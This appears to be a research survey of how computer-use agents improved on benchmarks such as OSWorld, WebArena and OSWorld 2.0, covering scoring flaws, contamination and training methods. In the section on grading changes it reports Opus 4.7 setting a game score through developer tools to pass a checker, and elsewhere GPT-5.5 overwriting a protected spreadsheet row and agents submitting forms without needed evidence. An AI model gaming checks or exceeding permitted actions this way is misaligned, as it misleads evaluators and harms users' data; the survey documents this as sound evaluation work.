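WebArena, the benchmark of self-hosted websites, is older than OSWorld. The best GPT-4 agent in the WebArena paper scored 14.41% in July 2023. In January 2025 OpenAI reported 58.1% for its Computer-Using Agent, one percentage point above the best earlier browser-only agent. The rise from 14.41% to 58.1% averages 0.12 log-odds a month, close to the average for the Claude models on OSWorld.

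But scores rose earlier on the web than on the desktop. OpenAI's model passed 58% of the WebArena tasks when it passed only 38% of the OSWorld tasks, and Claude didn't reach comparable scores on the desktop until the autumn. Most of the early gains on the web therefore came before the fast summer of 2025. Two scores 18 months apart can't show whether those gains were gradual or came in a few jumps, particularly as different teams built the agents.

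Scores on live websites have since risen further. In August 2026, an agent called Hark led the human-judged ranking for Online-Mind2Web, completing 97.7% of the benchmark's 300 tasks, according to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026). Yutori warns against comparing scores from different benchmarks, and this score can't be added to the WebArena series. It does suggest that ordinary browser tasks remained easier for agents than desktop tasks.

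Scores on phone tasks rose in a pattern closer to that of desktop scores. When the AndroidWorld benchmark appeared in May 2024, its designers' best agent passed 30.6% of the 116 tasks. UI-TARS, a family of models that ByteDance trains specifically to operate interfaces, reached 46.6% in January 2025, and its successor UI-TARS-2 reached 73.3% that September. The log-odds of success rose by 0.09 a month over the first interval and 0.16 a month over the second, so progress on phone tasks also sped up during 2025.

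The UI-TARS models allow a more direct comparison, since the OSWorld maintainers tested both generations with 100 steps. The January model scored 27.1% on desktop tasks and the September model scored 53.1%, a gain of 1.11 in log-odds. Over the same eight months, the gain on phone tasks in AndroidWorld was 1.15. AndroidWorld is a small benchmark, so such a close match is partly luck. Even so, the similar gains suggest that ByteDance did more than teach its models the quirks of LibreOffice and Ubuntu.

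Google made a related check in October 2025 using AndroidWorld, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* describes as a test of whether the model's skill generalises to another kind of device and another set of actions. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* reports that the model beat the rivals Google chose for comparison on both phone and browser tasks. Some of those results came from Google's own tests and some from an outside firm, so they are better evidence that skill carries over between devices than of exactly when any jump happened.

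## How much of the rise is an effect of the tests?

The best single-model score on OSWorld rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 86.0% in August 2026. Some of that rise may have come from changes to the tasks, lenient checking or training on similar tasks. Other faults in the tests lower scores and so hide progress.

### Repairs and decay

Epoch AI found that the July 2025 revision changed most of OSWorld's instructions, and that the maintainers had since changed about 10% more. XLANG Lab, which made the revision, says that about ten people worked through some 300 reported faults and fixed broken tasks mostly by changing the checker, rewriting the instruction only when they had to. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but which one is right matters little for the trend, because a more tolerant checker and a clearer instruction both tend to raise scores.

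One task, for example, asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent can reasonably include or skip the empty line between them, and the lab decided to accept both answers. Many of the reports came from companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. These companies have a strong reason to report a checker that rejects their agent's correct work and much less reason to report one that accepts bad work, so the repairs were probably biased towards raising scores.

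Errors in the tests can't have made much difference to the 2024 score, because an agent that rarely finishes a task rarely produces a correct result that a checker could wrongly reject. Even if all 102 tasks the human testers failed were impossible, and the best 2024 agent's 45 passes all came from the other 267, it would have scored only 17% on those 267.

The Claude models' rise from 35.6% to 86.0% was measured entirely on the revised tasks, so only later edits could have inflated it. Edits to ten percent of the tasks, about 36, would add ten points if every one turned a failure into a pass. Epoch AI counted these edits when the best score was "almost 70%", probably in the last months of 2025, soon after Claude Sonnet 4.5's unusually large gain. The edits probably contributed little to that gain, because easier tasks should have helped Sonnet 4.5 at every step budget, and with 50 steps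 it scored less than two points above the earlier trend.

Changes to live websites, by contrast, lower scores. About 10% of the tasks depend on live sites, according to Epoch AI. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. The checker looks for items at exact places in the page's code, so a redesign would make the task impossible to pass. Another task relied on a download option that speedtest.net later removed. XLANG Lab has replaced some sites and worked around others that block automated visitors, but any broken tasks it has missed make the newest scores too low.

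### Typing instead of clicking

A correct score can also measure something other than skill with a graphical interface. One Epoch AI reviewer sorted every OSWorld task, and a second checked a sample. They judged that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window for typed commands. In one of these, the agent must force-quit a frozen word processor from the command line. In another 30%, a script can replace much of the clicking, such as when filling every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it.

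Agents do use code instead of the graphical interface, sometimes without an official tool for running it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download two Python spreadsheet packages while compiling a table of contacts, though its scaffold had no coding tool. Other teams provide such tools. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), the agent sees only screenshots but also has a command line and a file editor, so it can change a document without opening the program a person would use.

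*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reports a test of how many graphical interface tasks agents can complete by typing commands. The researchers installed two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, inside the test machines and gave them the OSWorld-Verified tasks, with no added software for controlling the screen. Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 54.0% of the tasks, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, passed 49.9%. The same models score 78.7% and 78.0% as ordinary computer-use agents. Codex's result would have beaten every single model on the official leaderboard before Sonnet 4.5.

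An audit raised the coding agents' scores to 71.8% and 68.5%. If it only changed failures to passes, it changed more than a third of the failures, perhaps because many checkers test for traces left only by using the graphical interface. The audited scores aren't comparable with the 78%, because an audit might have raised that figure too.

Language models became much better at coding over the same two years, so part of the rise could come from coding skill rather than skill with graphical interfaces. Epoch AI's categories limit how large that part can be. 45% of the tasks need little clicking, and another 8% are impossible by design. Even if Claude Fable 5 passed all of those, it must have passed at least 70% of the other tasks to reach 86.0%. The best agent of 2024 can't have passed more than 26% of those other tasks, even if all its successes were among them.

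That calculation depends on Epoch AI having sorted the tasks correctly. If scripts can complete 72% of the tasks, as Codex's audited score might suggest, the same arithmetic guarantees only a small improvement on the rest, from at most 44% in 2024 to at least 50% now. Nearly all the progress could then, in theory, be in typing scripts.

The clicks themselves are better evidence that agents improved. In OSWorld-Pro, the newer benchmark from a team at NVIDIA that includes Yi Dong, a model judges whether each step of an attempt made progress towards part of the task. By this measure, 89% of Claude Opus 5's clicks succeeded. Attempts to drag or move something succeeded 41% of the time for Opus 4.7 and 74% for its successor, Opus 4.8. In 2024, Xie and colleagues had found inaccurate clicks in more than three quarters of the failures they examined. The measures differ, but pointing has almost certainly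 improved a lot.

### Right answers marked wrong, and wrong ones marked right

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked how often a recorded failure is real. They drew 150 failed attempts from the public records of five benchmarks, 57 of them from three agents' runs on OSWorld-Verified. Two AI models from different companies judged each attempt from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Without seeing the models' answers, two groups of people then judged 104 of the attempts, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure.

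They concluded that 15.3% of the failures were wrong verdicts, with a plausible range of about 10% to 22%. On OSWorld the figure was 10 out of 57, or 17.5%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 29%. In eight of the ten, the agent had done the task in a way the checker didn't recognise. The other two tasks were broken. One was about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

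The judges sometimes disagreed about what counts as success. On the 104 attempts they all reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7%, according to one AI model, to 20.2%, according to one human group. The 15.3% is therefore a rough figure, but even the strictest judge found that some failures were not the agent's fault.

Marking successful attempts as failures understates progress. If 17.5% of Claude Opus 5's recorded failures on OSWorld were actually successes, its correct score would be about 86% instead of 83.4%. A weak agent's score would rise by less than its many failures suggest, because it has few successful attempts that could be wrongly marked as failures.

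False passes would have the opposite effect, but the audit included no passes, and Dong and colleagues leave that check to others. The check matters more with every year of training, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts, including a sloppy result or a trick. There is less evidence about the size of this problem than about the size of any other threat to the trend.

### Company figures and official ones

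OpenAI announced a score of 38.1% for its first agent, but the maintainers measured about 31%. The gap is odd because the maintainers used the repaired tasks, which should have been easier if anything. OpenAI may have had a better scaffold, or a different version of the model from the one it offered to the public. XLANG Lab complains that some teams altered tasks in their own copies to get higher scores, but it doesn't name any, and no evidence links the complaint to OpenAI.

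Companies don't always overstate their scores. Anthropic's own figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly below the one in Yutori's copy of the official results. Self-reporting also can't explain the overall rise from 12.24% to 86.0%, because the maintainers measured the first score themselves and list the second as verified. It can only distort the progress recorded between those scores, including the size of OpenAI's jump in January 2025.

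### The inflated web scores of 2025

WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites, is the clearest case of a test that made web agents look better than they were. By early 2025 several developers claimed scores close to 90% on it. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked how hard the tasks were by building a deliberately crude agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It completed 51 of the 100 WebVoyager tasks they sampled.

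The grading was lenient as well. WebVoyager's automatic judge relied partly on the agent's final message, which often included results the agent hadn't found. When the judge ran on GPT-4o, its grades matched those of human graders on only 74% of attempts.

Xue and colleagues therefore assembled Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 websites. They told the agents not to use Google and had at least two people grade each attempt. OpenAI's Operator, the product built on its Computer-Using Agent, completed 61.3% of the tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28% and 31%. One of these was SeeAct, released in early 2024, so some of the newer agents with high WebVoyager scores did no better on these tasks than a system a year older.

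But the same results also show a large rise that soft grading doesn't explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 29.0% of these tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released four months later, completed nearly twice as many. Both models had the same tasks and human graders.

Scores on the stricter test also rose quickly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the best of 22 independent runs on Online-Mind2Web, using two existing scaffolds, reached 42.3%. By August 2026, Hark had reached 97.7% on the benchmark's human-judged ranking. Xue and colleagues were right that the scores of early 2025 were too high, but web agents did improve within a year or so.

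### Practising on the test

A test is contaminated if a model has seen its tasks or answers beforehand, or can look them up during an attempt. OSWorld is highly vulnerable to both. Its tasks, checkers and answer files are public, and Xie and colleagues also publish the records of officially verified attempts, many of which are in effect worked solutions. The test machines are connected to the internet, so an agent could download the expected result during a task. Epoch AI rates the risk of contamination as medium and knows of no agent that has cheated this way.

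Some academic work trains on the test openly. *ComputerSD* used 222 of the 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks both to train an agent and to evaluate it. It kept the other 139, which involve Chrome or several programs at once, to test whether the skill carried over. This is a legitimate way to study a training method, as long as nobody compares the score on the 222 tasks with the score of an agent that never trained on them.

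Close imitations are more common. *OSGym* (2025) introduces 244 training tasks in OSWorld's style, which involve many of the same programs but were written to avoid duplicating any of the originals. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) automates the writing of such tasks with what its prompts call an "OSWorld task synthesis system". One model writes a program that sets up the machine, another writes the checker, and a third makes a correct result and some near misses. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) also keeps its test tasks separate from those used to produce its training data.

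Keeping training tasks separate from test tasks prevents an agent from memorising answers, but the agent can still specialise in a dozen programs on one Linux desktop and learn what OSWorld's checkers accept. Whether that is a fault depends on how one interprets the score. Practice with LibreOffice produces real skill with LibreOffice, but not necessarily with anything else.

None of these papers shows what the large companies train on. The best available evidence is how their models do on new tasks, and OSWorld-Pro provides 305. Its tasks involve 3.45 programs on average, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and have about nine parts each, which the agent must complete in order. An attempt succeeds if the agent completes every part that human annotators considered possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judges the attempts. It agreed with people on whether a part was complete 94% of the time, almost as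 often as two people agreed with each other.

Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld and 75.7% on this newer test. That is a small drop given that the newer tasks are longer and use less familiar programs, so its OSWorld score is probably not mostly memory. MiniMax M3, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, falls from 75.2% to 28.9%. The gap between the two models widens from eight points on OSWorld to 47 on the newer test.

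Length alone is unlikely to explain this. If an OSWorld-Pro task were as hard as about one and a half OSWorld tasks in a row, Opus 5 would drop from 83% to roughly its actual OSWorld-Pro score, but M3 would drop only to 65%. Narrow training is a plausible explanation. M3 completed 40.2% of the tasks involving less common programs and 10.1% of those on unfamiliar versions of Linux, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the unfamiliar versions, completing 78.5% of those tasks.

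M3's collapse might instead come from a mismatch between the model's coordinates and the scaffold's. M3 often chose the right target but missed it when clicking, and only 39% of its clicks made progress, which is strange for a model that passes three quarters of OSWorld with a mouse and keyboard. A coordinate mismatch would produce exactly this pattern. The collapse is therefore a reason to distrust M3's OSWorld score, but it doesn't prove that MiniMax trained on the test.

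### Why 72% is a poor finishing line

The human testers' score of 72.36% is probably too low a threshold for human-level performance. The testers were students who were new to the programs, and the original checkers must have marked some of their correct answers wrong too. If 17.5% of their recorded failures were wrong verdicts, the rate found in the audit, they completed about 77% of the tasks. XLANG Lab retested agents when it repaired the benchmark, but kept using the students' old score.

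An agent and a person can also get the same score with very different performances. Dong and colleagues judged 122 failures to be genuine, and the most common kind, 29.5% of them, was an agent repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". On OSWorld-Pro, Claude Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. People get stuck too, but they usually notice sooner. An employer would have to supervise an agent and a person quite differently, even if both passed 72% of a test.

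Time doesn't count in the score either. *cua-speedrun* (2026) cites an earlier study, OSWorld-Human, which found that agents took longer than people on these tasks. The tasks are also short, with agents needing fewer than 30 steps on average, compared with more than 250 in *OSWorld 2.0*. A pass rate above 72% therefore shows only that agents complete more of these short tasks than a group of beginners did.

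### How many of the 74 points?

A deliberately harsh tally gives a sense of how much of the rise the tests could have manufactured.

| Assumption | Points removed |
|---|---|
| Every task the human testers failed in 2024 was impossible, so the starting score should be 17% | 5 |
| Every edit since July 2025 turned a failure into a pass | 10 |
| The 10% of tasks in which Epoch AI found serious errors all gave agents undeserved passes | 10 |
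| Opus 5's whole drop on OSWorld-Pro reflects practice on OSWorld-like tasks | 8 |

Together these four assumptions remove 33 of the 74 points and leave 41, but all four are too pessimistic. Many of the errors Epoch AI found make a task harder. In one, the stored answer is 24.93 but Epoch AI's own calculation gives 25.27, so an agent that calculated correctly would fail. OSWorld-Pro's tasks are also longer than OSWorld's, which would lower scores even if OSWorld's were not inflated. Wrongly failed attempts and broken websites hide a few points of real progress. A more realistic guess is that the tests account for 5 to 15 points, or at most about a fifth of the rise.

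That guess could be too low if checkers that look sound are accepting a lot of bad work, which only an audit of passes would reveal. But for the true rise to be only half the reported one, more than two in five of Fable 5's passes would have to be false. The guess also counts a task completed by script as a real success, so it reflects progress at completing tasks by any method, rather than at clicking. It doesn't account for the newer tests' larger step budgets.

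## Do the gains carry over to work that takes hours?

The best models pass more than four in five of OSWorld's short tasks, which take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0*, published by XLANG Lab in June 2026, tests agents on 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of them.

### The first results

XLANG Lab tested seven model families. Every agent worked from screenshots and could take up to 500 steps per task. The table shows each model's main result and its OSWorld-Verified score for short tasks. The first three models could send several actions in one step, and the others sent one at a time.

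| Model | Short tasks, success rate | Long tasks, success rate | Long tasks, partial score | Cost per long task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83% | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78% | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75% | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73% | 4.6% | 22.1% | $6.60 |
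| Qwen 3.7-Plus | – | 2.8% | 21.5% | $3.80 |

Scores on short tasks predict scores on long ones poorly. Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3 are within about three points of each other on short tasks, with Sonnet slightly behind. On long tasks, Sonnet's partial score is nearly double that of the other two.

The costs are for attempts, most of which failed. Opus 4.8 cost about $350 per task it finished, and GPT-5.5 cost just under $200. Neither figure includes the time a person would need to check which attempts had worked.

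Higher success rates also took many more tokens. GPT-5.5 reached 13.0% with about 37,000 output tokens per task, or fewer than 3,000 per percentage point. Opus 4.7 used about 150,000 to reach 18.2%, and Opus 4.8 used 224,000 to reach 20.6%, so each further point took about 20,000 to 30,000 extra tokens. XLANG Lab concludes that closing the remaining gap will take disproportionately more computation at run time. The data don't establish this, because they come from three different models, and a better model may need fewer tokens. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) reports that the later Claude Opus 5 cost $23.70 per task, a third of Opus 4.8's cost, and had a much higher partial score. Simular sells a rival agent, so it had no reason to exaggerate Opus 5's results.

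Comparing one model at different step budgets is a cleaner test of whether longer runs help. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop *OSWorld 2.0*, keeps a leaderboard for the benchmark. On it, Opus 4.7 finished 4.6% of tasks with 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500 when it sent one action at a time. Its partial score rose from 20.3% to 39.8% and then 49.1%. Raising the budget from 300 to 500 steps therefore added nine points of partial credit but only one finished task. GPT-5.5 finished 13% of tasks at all three budgets.

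### Length, and what length leaves out

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison finished more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any of the tasks that take longer.

Success rates should decline somewhat as tasks get longer if each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. The zero is an imprecise estimate, because splitting 108 tasks by length leaves few in each group. If a group had 15 tasks and an agent's true success rate were 10%, the agent would still finish none of them about a fifth of the time.

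Even on the shortest tasks, these agents failed more than three-quarters of the time. XLANG Lab compared how hard the tasks were for people and for agents, using the average partial score of five models to measure difficulty for agents. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents (an average score above 70%), and 44% were hard (below 30%).

The research group METR found that agents' success on software tasks mostly depends on how long the tasks take people. XLANG Lab argues that this pattern carries over only partly to computer use. One reason is that some quick tasks depend on timing. On a hotel booking site, for example, a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent has to work out from a screenshot where to click, and the close button has moved by the time the click arrives.

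### How an expense claim goes wrong

The expense claim is a good example of a longer task. The agent gathers evidence from an inbox, a bank's website and an earlier claim, and a model that passes 78% of short tasks is capable of each part on its own.

Opus 4.7 transferred much of the evidence to the company's old-fashioned claims portal by clicking through it, but lost the exact daily allowance and attachment details before it submitted the form. *OSWorld 2.0* says such losses happen because current agents often store what they have learned only in their running reasoning, which gets compressed as the attempt goes on. An amount the agent read early may therefore be missing or slightly wrong when it fills in the form hundreds of steps later.

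A careful clerk would catch this by comparing the finished form with the receipts. Agents tend to assume the form is right once they have submitted it. Simular gives an example from another task, booking vaccinations. The patient's name in the documents is "Jeniffer". GPT-5.6 Sol typed "Jennifer" four times, the site accepted it, and the agent never compared the name on the confirmation page with the original. It scored zero. Simular picked the example because its own agent scored full marks on it, but the mistake is the kind that XLANG Lab describes.

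New emails can change the expense claim partway through, and chat messages can change a purchase-order task in the same way. One message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request, and a later one changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 left the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed a colleague's approval. When a visa application was missing financial evidence, weaker agents submitted the form without asking the user for the evidence.

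An agent can fail a task with incoming messages before any message arrives, so a low score on such tasks doesn't prove that the messages caused the failures. XLANG Lab therefore examined attempts by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 to see whether the agent had reached the relevant difficulty and, if so, whether it had coped. The agents did worst when they had to infer something unstated, track many items, resolve a conflict between sources or keep up with changes. All of these depend on what the paper calls hidden state, meaning facts about the task that the agent must discover and remember because neither the instruction nor the current screen contains them.

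The agents also spent little effort on fixing their mistakes. XLANG Lab divided the attempts into five-step stretches and classified what the agent was doing in each. Finding things on the screen took up 15.5% of the activity and checking results took up 9.8%, but every model spent less than 7% on recovering from errors and repairing them. These agents failed at least four tasks in five, so the low share is more likely due to mistakes they didn't notice or didn't act on than to a lack of mistakes. The classification doesn't show how much better they would do if they spent more time on repairs.

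### What the scores since June measure

Developers soon reported scores of 62% to 78% on OSWorld 2.0. These are partial scores, so the right comparison is with Opus 4.8's 54.8%. Comparing them with 20.6% would greatly overstate the improvement.

Simular's agent Sai finished 28.25% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 and earned a partial score of 73%. Simular's announcement called the partial score a "success rate", which made it easy to mistake for the share of tasks finished. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, concluded that roughly three-quarters of the tasks could run without human intervention, but nearly three-quarters still needed somebody to complete or correct the work.

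Steel.dev lists scores with notes on where each one came from, which helps to separate them. The table below also draws on Snorkel's leaderboard and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). A dash means the score came without a figure for full completion.

| Agent | Partial score | Success rate | Task set | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Release not stated | Snorkel AI |
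| Navigator n2 | 65.2% | – | Release not stated | Yutori, its developer |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Release not stated | Snorkel AI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | – | August release, offline tasks | Google |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | – | August release, offline tasks | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | August release, offline tasks | OpenAI |
| Sai, August | 73.0% | 28.3% | OSWorld 2.0 | Simular |
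| Sai, October | 77.3% | 41.7% | OSWorld 2.1 | Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.7% | 44.3% | Probably OSWorld 2.1 | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | August release, modified | Anthropic |

The offline tasks are the ones that work without internet access. Google reported the best of three runs. Snorkel and Simular both helped develop the benchmark, so neither is fully independent of it.

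Changing the tasks and grading can affect a score as much as changing the model. Anthropic first reported a partial score of 66.1% for Claude Fable 5. In a later comparison on the August tasks, according to Vellum, the same model scored 72.9% and Opus 5 rose from 70.6% to 75.4%. Steel.dev notes that Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading for its test of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% under those conditions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline tasks, so the two scores don't show whether Fable 5.1 is better.

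OpenAI offers a fairer comparison between Astra and Opus 5. On the offline tasks, Astra scored slightly higher, with 72.6% to Opus 5's 70.2%. The benchmark's team ran Opus 5 themselves. Based on a simulation, OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Changes to the grading can also lower scores. One task asks the agent to reach a target score in Chrome's built-in dinosaur game. Opus 4.7 opened the browser's developer tools, set the score to 150 directly and sent it to the server. The original checker accepted this, according to Simular, but the current one gives zero to any attempt that uses those tools. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their 216 attempts, though many of these bypasses may have been harmless ways of doing the task.

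### Has full completion jumped?

Full completion has risen quickly, though by less than the headlines suggest. Epoch AI uses full completion for its chart of the benchmark, which avoids mixing the two measures. On Snorkel's leaderboard, with several actions per step and maximum reasoning effort, three successive Opus models finished 18.2%, 20.6% and 31.4% of the tasks. OpenAI's models rose from 13.0% for GPT-5.5 to 27.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Simular reports only 23.1% for Sol.

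The gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is about a dozen tasks and is unlikely to be due to chance. Even at medium effort, Opus 5 finished 25.3% of the long tasks, more than Opus 4.8 did at maximum effort. Both models score about 83% on the short tasks, so a test built around two-minute tasks would not have shown the improvement.

In log-odds, Opus's score rose by 0.15 from the first of these models to the second, and by 0.57 from the second to the third. The first gain is only two or three tasks, too few to establish a trend, so the larger second gain isn't clear evidence of a jump. Some of the second gain may also come from repairs to the benchmark, because Snorkel doesn't state which release of the tasks it used for Opus 5.

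Snorkel's highest result, 44.3% for Opus 5, probably comes from a different version of the test than the other Opus 5 result, because its partial score of 77.67% is identical to the one Simular quotes for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.1. If so, changing the test raised the model's success rate by 13 points, more than Opus 5 had gained over Opus 4.8. Sai's success rate also rose by about 13 points between the two versions, though Simular may have improved the agent in the meantime.

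The unrounded figure, 44.33%, is also odd because no whole number of the 108 tasks produces it. Finishing 47 would give 43.52%, and finishing 48 would give 44.44%. But 43 out of 97 rounds to 44.33%, so Snorkel's run may have left out 11 tasks. Counting those as failures would lower the score to 39.8%. That is close to the 39.6% that Vellum gives from Anthropic's own test, but the two tests differ in too many ways for the match to be conclusive.

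Full completion also depends on the scaffold. *StateAct* raised Opus 4.8's rate from 20.6% to 26.9%, at about a ninth of the cost, by having the model work mostly through code. MiniMax's success rate rose much more between models, from 4.6% for M3 to 26.9% for M3.1 Flash. Part of that gain could come from fixing how the model connects to the scaffold, since M3 could send only one action per step and may have suffered from the coordinate mismatch suspected in its OSWorld-Pro results.

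The gap between the partial score and full completion changed little as full completion rose. It was 36.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 34.2 for Opus 4.8. For Opus 5, it was 36.9 points in the first Snorkel result and 33.3 in the second. The agents are getting further into each task and finishing more of them, but they still leave many tasks nearly finished.

### Tasks that users choose

Researchers wrote the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, whereas *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let users bring their own. A user typed a request, and two anonymous agents attempted it on identical cloud computers. The user then watched both recordings, judged whether each agent had done the task correctly and said which was better. After discarding unsuitable requests and weak agents, the researchers kept 2,201 votes on 12 agents, all from 2024 and 2025.

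They turned the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength β. The probability that users prefer agent A to agent B is e^(β_A) / (e^(β_A) + e^(β_B)). On their scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1,167 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second with 1,140, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that users would prefer Sonnet 4 to 3.7 Sonnet about 54% of the time.

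Some of the gains on standard tests carried over to these requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 35.8% of its tasks right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 52.3%. Sonnet 4 got 52.0%, although it had scored about six points higher than 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld-Verified. Each model received 400 to 500 votes, so a real gain of that size could fail to show up by chance.

CoACT-1's result casts more doubt on the standard benchmarks. This scaffold, which lets its models write code, had led the first official OSWorld-Verified results with 60.8%, well ahead of Sonnet 4. On users' own tasks it got 41.8% right, ten points behind Sonnet 4. With only 110 votes, the margin of error is about nine points either way, but CoACT-1 is still very unlikely to have kept a lead as large as the one it had on OSWorld-Verified. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of agents like this one to errors in choosing and using tools.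 They also found that users cared most about whether the task was done correctly, and gave extra credit to agents that corrected themselves or asked sensible questions.

Agents' Last Exam tests long professional assignments with checkable results, but it is weaker evidence about skill with graphical interfaces. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, only 34% of the exam's public tasks list graphical software as the main tool, and agents may also use typed commands, code and web services. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reported that Claude Fable 5 had passed none of the hardest tasks soon after its release in June. By late November, its successor, Fable 5.2, led Snorkel's ranking for version 1.1 of the exam with a pass rate of 46.9% across all tiers.

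Partial credit also complicates the results on this benchmark. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points uses the partial-credit measure. Astra's average covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. OpenAI also says Astra costs about 5% as much as Fable. If that is correct, the difference in cost is much larger than the difference in scores.

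## Which training methods taught models to operate interfaces?

In 2024, an agent could write a sensible plan for duplicating two slides and then click in the wrong place. Since then, developers have first taught models to find things on a screen, then trained them to copy recordings of computer use, and then had them practise on virtual machines while a program graded the results. Several Chinese companies and universities have published detailed accounts of this training, some with the score after each stage.

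### Finding the button

A grounding example consists of a screenshot, a short description of an element and that element's position. A program can visit web pages, save screenshots and label them without human help, because a page's code lists its buttons and links and the browser can report where each one appears. *UI-TARS* (2025) reports that when ByteDance built its first UI-TARS model, public collections gave the positions of 14.8 million elements on web pages but only 1.1 million on desktop screens.

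Developers can make up for a shortage of training examples with synthetic ones. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) introduced Jedi, which breaks interfaces into parts and uses them to generate new training examples. When software draws a screen, it sets the position of every button, so nobody has to label the buttons by hand.

Scores rose quickly on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether models can find small targets on large professional screens. GPT-4o found 0.8% of the targets. The largest model in the first UI-TARS family found 38.1%, and a much smaller Jedi model found 39.5%. UI-TARS-1.5, released later in 2025, found 61.6%.

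Most of these models learned to predict the exact centre of each element. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) argues that this is the wrong target, since a click anywhere inside a button works. In a search box 600 pixels wide, a click 250 pixels left of the centre would open the box, but this training treats it as an error. On an icon 16 pixels wide, a click 10 pixels left of the centre would miss.

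GTA1 trains the model with a reward instead of teaching it to predict an element's centre. The model proposes several positions for the same element, and each earns 1 if it falls inside the element's box and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the successful positions more likely. This requires accurate boxes, but a box can end up beside its button if the page is still loading or moving. Savarese and colleagues therefore ran a separate detector over each screenshot and discarded any example whose box didn't sufficiently overlap something the detector had found.

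They also dropped the written reasoning that other teams had their models produce before each click. The reasoning made clicking less accurate on still screenshots but helped in live tasks, where the model could consider the goal and its earlier steps.

The argument for rewarding hits is convincing, but published scores don't yet show a large advantage. Among models with three billion parameters, two trained with rewards found 35.7% and 37.1% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets, and Jedi, trained to predict centres, found 36.1%. The three models were trained on different data, so comparing their scores is a poor test of the method.

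Pointing accuracy eventually stopped being the main constraint on completing whole tasks. In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for the Chinese company Meituan from a general model, Qwen3-VL-32B. The success rate on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whole tasks, rose from 41.0% to 56.7%, even though the score on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests pointing at small targets, fell from 57.1% to 49.8%. The researchers attribute the drop to unsuitable general data that they had mixed into the training.

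### Copying recorded work

Imitation trains a model on recorded trajectories. At each step, the model receives the instruction, the recent screenshots and the earlier actions, and training raises the probability the model assigns to the recorded action. The loss is the same as in ordinary language-model training.

For the first UI-TARS model, from January 2025, ByteDance collected public data that included about 145,000 recorded phone tasks and 6,400 web tasks, but no desktop tasks. It had annotators carry out tasks on PCs while a tool recorded them. It also filtered two huge web collections for illustrated software tutorials and kept about six million.

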